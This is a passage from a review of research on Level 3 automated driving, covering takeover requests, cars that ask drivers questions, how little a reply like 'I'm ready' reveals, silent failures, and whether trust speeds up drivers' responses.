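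Bazilinskyy and colleagues studied this in real Dutch traffic jams with eight professional driving assessors, who train future driving examiners. In this Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden driver operated the car. Each assessor sat in the back at a dummy steering wheel and watched a live view of the road on a screen. They could look away from the road while the supposed Level 3 system was on, and pressed two buttons to take over.

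The assessors received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent requests to take over, and took over another 43 times without being asked. They often did so because the car was holding up traffic or leaving a large gap that might irritate other drivers. One assessor felt constantly "on the edge of the takeover".

When a request came, the assessors checked their mirrors and looked for the cause. If they found none, some wondered what they had missed. Searching takes attention away from driving, so it might help if the car gave the reason for the request. But the experimenters could trigger requests at random to imitate system errors, so some requests had no cause to find.

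The participants were experts on a short drive and had to think aloud, which would keep most people alert. One of them attributed his vigilance to his profession. The study therefore shows more about good anticipation than about how ordinary owners behave.

In *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* (Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson, 2025), 16 ordinary drivers used a Volvo on a public highway in Gothenburg. They operated the manual and Level 2 modes themselves, while a hidden driver in the back controlled the car in the supposed Level 3 mode. After the first takeover request, three people were unsure which mode the car was in. Two of them had expected the car to return to Level 2, which they had used earlier, but it had switched to fully manual driving.

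A driver who makes this mistake may respond to the request promptly and then wait for lane centring that is no longer on. So the driver has to predict both when the handover will come and what the car will still do afterwards. Nobody reported this confusion after later requests, so people may learn the rule quickly.

Other mistakes suggest the two levels were hard to tell apart. Five people took their hands off the wheel in Level 2, where they had to keep them on, and three kept their hands on it in Level 3. Some of this may have been testing or habit. One of the three said they were still trying to work out the difference between the systems.

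### When the car asks for information

A car can involve its driver in decisions without handing over the driving. *Investigating the Effects of Driver-Vehicle Availability in Human-Autonomous Vehicle Teaming (HAVT)* (2025), a Human Factors and Ergonomics Society conference paper, describes a simulator study in which 14 people commuted in a Level 3 car while editing a work document. The road passed several construction sites, some with workers present. In one condition, the car displayed on-screen questions about possible dangers, which the driver answered by touch. If the driver didn't answer before the car reached a set distance from the site, the car decided by itself.

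In another condition, the driver was officially unavailable and could work without interruption. In the third, dense fog could stop the car from driving itself.

People felt most like a team when the car asked for their input (79%, compared with 57% when they could work undisturbed). Their answers were 93% accurate, but the car received an answer in time for only 64% of its questions. If late answers were as accurate as prompt ones, the car had a correct answer in time for about 60% of its questions.

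Drivers could evidently feel that they and the car were working as a team even when the teamwork failed. A driver who answers a question may assume that the car is using the answer, even if it arrived too late. The car could correct that assumption by confirming which answers it has used. It could also treat a missing answer as a sign that the driver is busy, and allow more time before any takeover.

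The results are preliminary. The study had only 14 participants, so the gap between 79% and 57% is three people, and the paper includes no statistical tests. Trust rose by only 4.6% over the session. Eleven people took control at least once, most often in the fog, and they saw this as helping the car rather than as a failure.

### "I'm ready"

A car that can hold a conversation could ask whether its driver is ready. In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, Feng (2026) draws on existing research to analyse what this would change. In her example, the driver of a Level 3 car is watching a film when the car approaches unfamiliar roadworks. The car asks the driver to stop the film and check the road. The driver looks up briefly and answers, "I'm ready."

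A driver who replies "I'm ready" may have understood the scene, or may just be doing as asked, expressing confidence in the car or trying to be cooperative. Feng separates looking at the road, understanding it, intending to take over and being able to control the car. These develop at different speeds, and the reply doesn't establish any of them.

Bayes' rule shows how little the reply may be worth. The numbers here are invented. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the driver has understood the roadworks, and compare two questions the car could ask:

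| Question and answer | Drivers who have understood and give this answer | Drivers who have not understood but give this answer | Probability of understanding afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you ready?" "Yes." | 95% | 75% | 0.56 |
| "Which lane is open?" Correct answer | 90% | 40% | 0.69 |

Most drivers say yes to the first question whether or not they have understood, so the answer hardly changes the estimate. The second question is better, but some drivers will guess correctly without having understood.

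Questions also take time. If the second exchange takes four seconds, a car at 110 km/h travels about 120 metres before it has the answer. Some of that time is still useful, because the driver has to look at the road to reply. Feng argues that a question is worth asking only if the likely improvement in the decision outweighs the attention and time it takes. The car must also have a safe plan while it waits, and another for an unclear answer or silence. It could, for instance, start slowing down before it asks.

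The conversation also makes the driver's glances harder to interpret. A driver who looks at the closed lane unprompted has probably noticed the problem. If the car has just mentioned the lane, the camera records the same glance even though the driver may not have understood anything yet. Software trained to judge readiness on drivers who weren't in conversation with the car could therefore overestimate it in drivers who are answering questions. Storing a driver's preferences doesn't solve this either, because a record of how they like to overtake doesn't show whether they are awake.

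Talking may at least keep drivers alert. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025) tested an assistant based on a large language model with 40 people on a test track. The assistant checked in with drivers during conditional automation and tried to draw their attention back to their surroundings. Feng reports that conversation can change how sleepy people feel and how engaged they appear, but that nobody has established whether it improves the takeover.

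Feng's last concern is that when the same voice recommends a route, explains a hazard and requests a takeover, the driver may stop treating these as separate abilities. Excellent restaurant tips could then lead the driver to trust the car's driving without good reason. Feng presents this as a hypothesis, "a mechanism to investigate". There is some evidence for the opposite case, since people in the *What Did My Car Say* experiment became less willing to let a car drive when its explanations were wrong, even though its driving had not changed.

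Researchers could test the hypothesis by varying the quality of a car's advice separately from the quality of its driving, then observing what people leave to the car and how closely they watch it. They would also have to include driving errors, since Feng warns that a pleasant conversation after a mistake might restore a driver's acceptance before the driving has improved.

### When no request comes

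In a silent failure, the system does not warn the driver, who must notice the problem before starting to take over. Such failures are especially dangerous at Level 3, where the driver is allowed to look away from the road.

In the 2019 meta-analysis, a takeover request shortened takeovers by 0.58 seconds, or about a fifth of the average. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies, reports a much larger reduction of 64.7%. The two reviews covered different experiments, and the effect probably depends on how obvious the problem is without an alert. A stopped lorry straight ahead is easier to notice than a slow drift towards the next lane.

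Both figures leave out people who never noticed. Counting how many drivers respond in time, as Victor and colleagues did on their test track, is more informative for silent failures. In a study of Level 3 driving with Dresden University of Technology, the German vehicle inspection company DEKRA (2024) found that noticing is also harder for drivers who are doing something else. Sharing the steering can help, since George and colleagues found that drivers reacted to silent failures sooner under shared than under traded control.

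In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, presented at the safety assessment conference PSAM 18, Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) compared failures with and without a warning. The analysis covered 50 people aged 19 to 39, each of whom took four drives of about five minutes in a simulated Level 3 car. At some point in each drive, the car began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely. A message to brake appeared when a collision was less than five seconds away, but only in two of the four drives.

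After each drive, people rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood the car, how far they agreed with its decisions and how trustworthy it was. The averages of the three answers were:

| | Low traffic | High traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Failure with warning | 4.96 | 4.35 |
| Failure without warning | 3.89 | 3.89 |

The car made the same mistake every time, so the difference between the rows came from the warning. The warning didn't make the car drive any better, but it seems reasonable to trust a car more if it reports its own failures, since the driver then has a better chance of correcting them. A single score can't show whether people trusted the car's driving or its warnings.

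Trust fell over the whole session. The share of participants who said they would feel safe in an automated vehicle dropped from 74% to 28%, and participants became less willing to leave the driving to the car when tired or bored. Guo and Yang's model would predict this after four failures in a row, although the experiment had no comparison group whose car drove well. Correa-Jullian and colleagues report the ratings by type of drive, not by order, so they don't show whether the first failure reduced trust more than the fourth.

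### Does trust speed up the response?

The fourth premise was that drivers rely on a car better when it has gained their trust by acting on their unstated intentions. Takeovers are a good test of this because they show what drivers do when they have to stop relying on the car.

The evidence mostly suggests that trust delays drivers' responses when a system fails without warning. In Liu and colleagues' study, drivers braked later the more they trusted their cruise control. The Volvo drivers who crashed also reported higher trust, although only afterwards.

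A requested takeover is different because the driver can trust the request as well as the driving. A driver who believes the car requests a takeover only when necessary will probably act at once, while one used to false alarms may first look for a reason. In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, drivers with an accurate voice assistant took over faster, which fits this explanation. But the experiment varied the assistant's accuracy, so it doesn't prove that trust made the difference.

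Trust may also affect takeovers through what drivers do beforehand. According to the meta-analysis, a driver who trusts a Level 3 car enough to pick up a phone will take over about 1.3 seconds later. Picking up the phone is reasonable if the car has allowed for that delay, but it is a mistake in a Level 2 car, however well the car usually drives.

The premise therefore doesn't hold in general. A car that correctly predicts when its driver wants to overtake may earn trust in its driving, and that kind of trust seems to make drivers slower to react when the car fails without warning. Correct predictions give drivers no particular reason to trust the car's takeover requests.

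A direct test would measure trust in the driving and trust in the requests separately, before anything goes wrong, and then compare how quickly and how well people take over with and without a warning. Correa-Jullian and colleagues have some of the data for such a test. They collected reaction times and crash records as well as trust ratings, and they plan to combine them, but their paper reports only the ratings.
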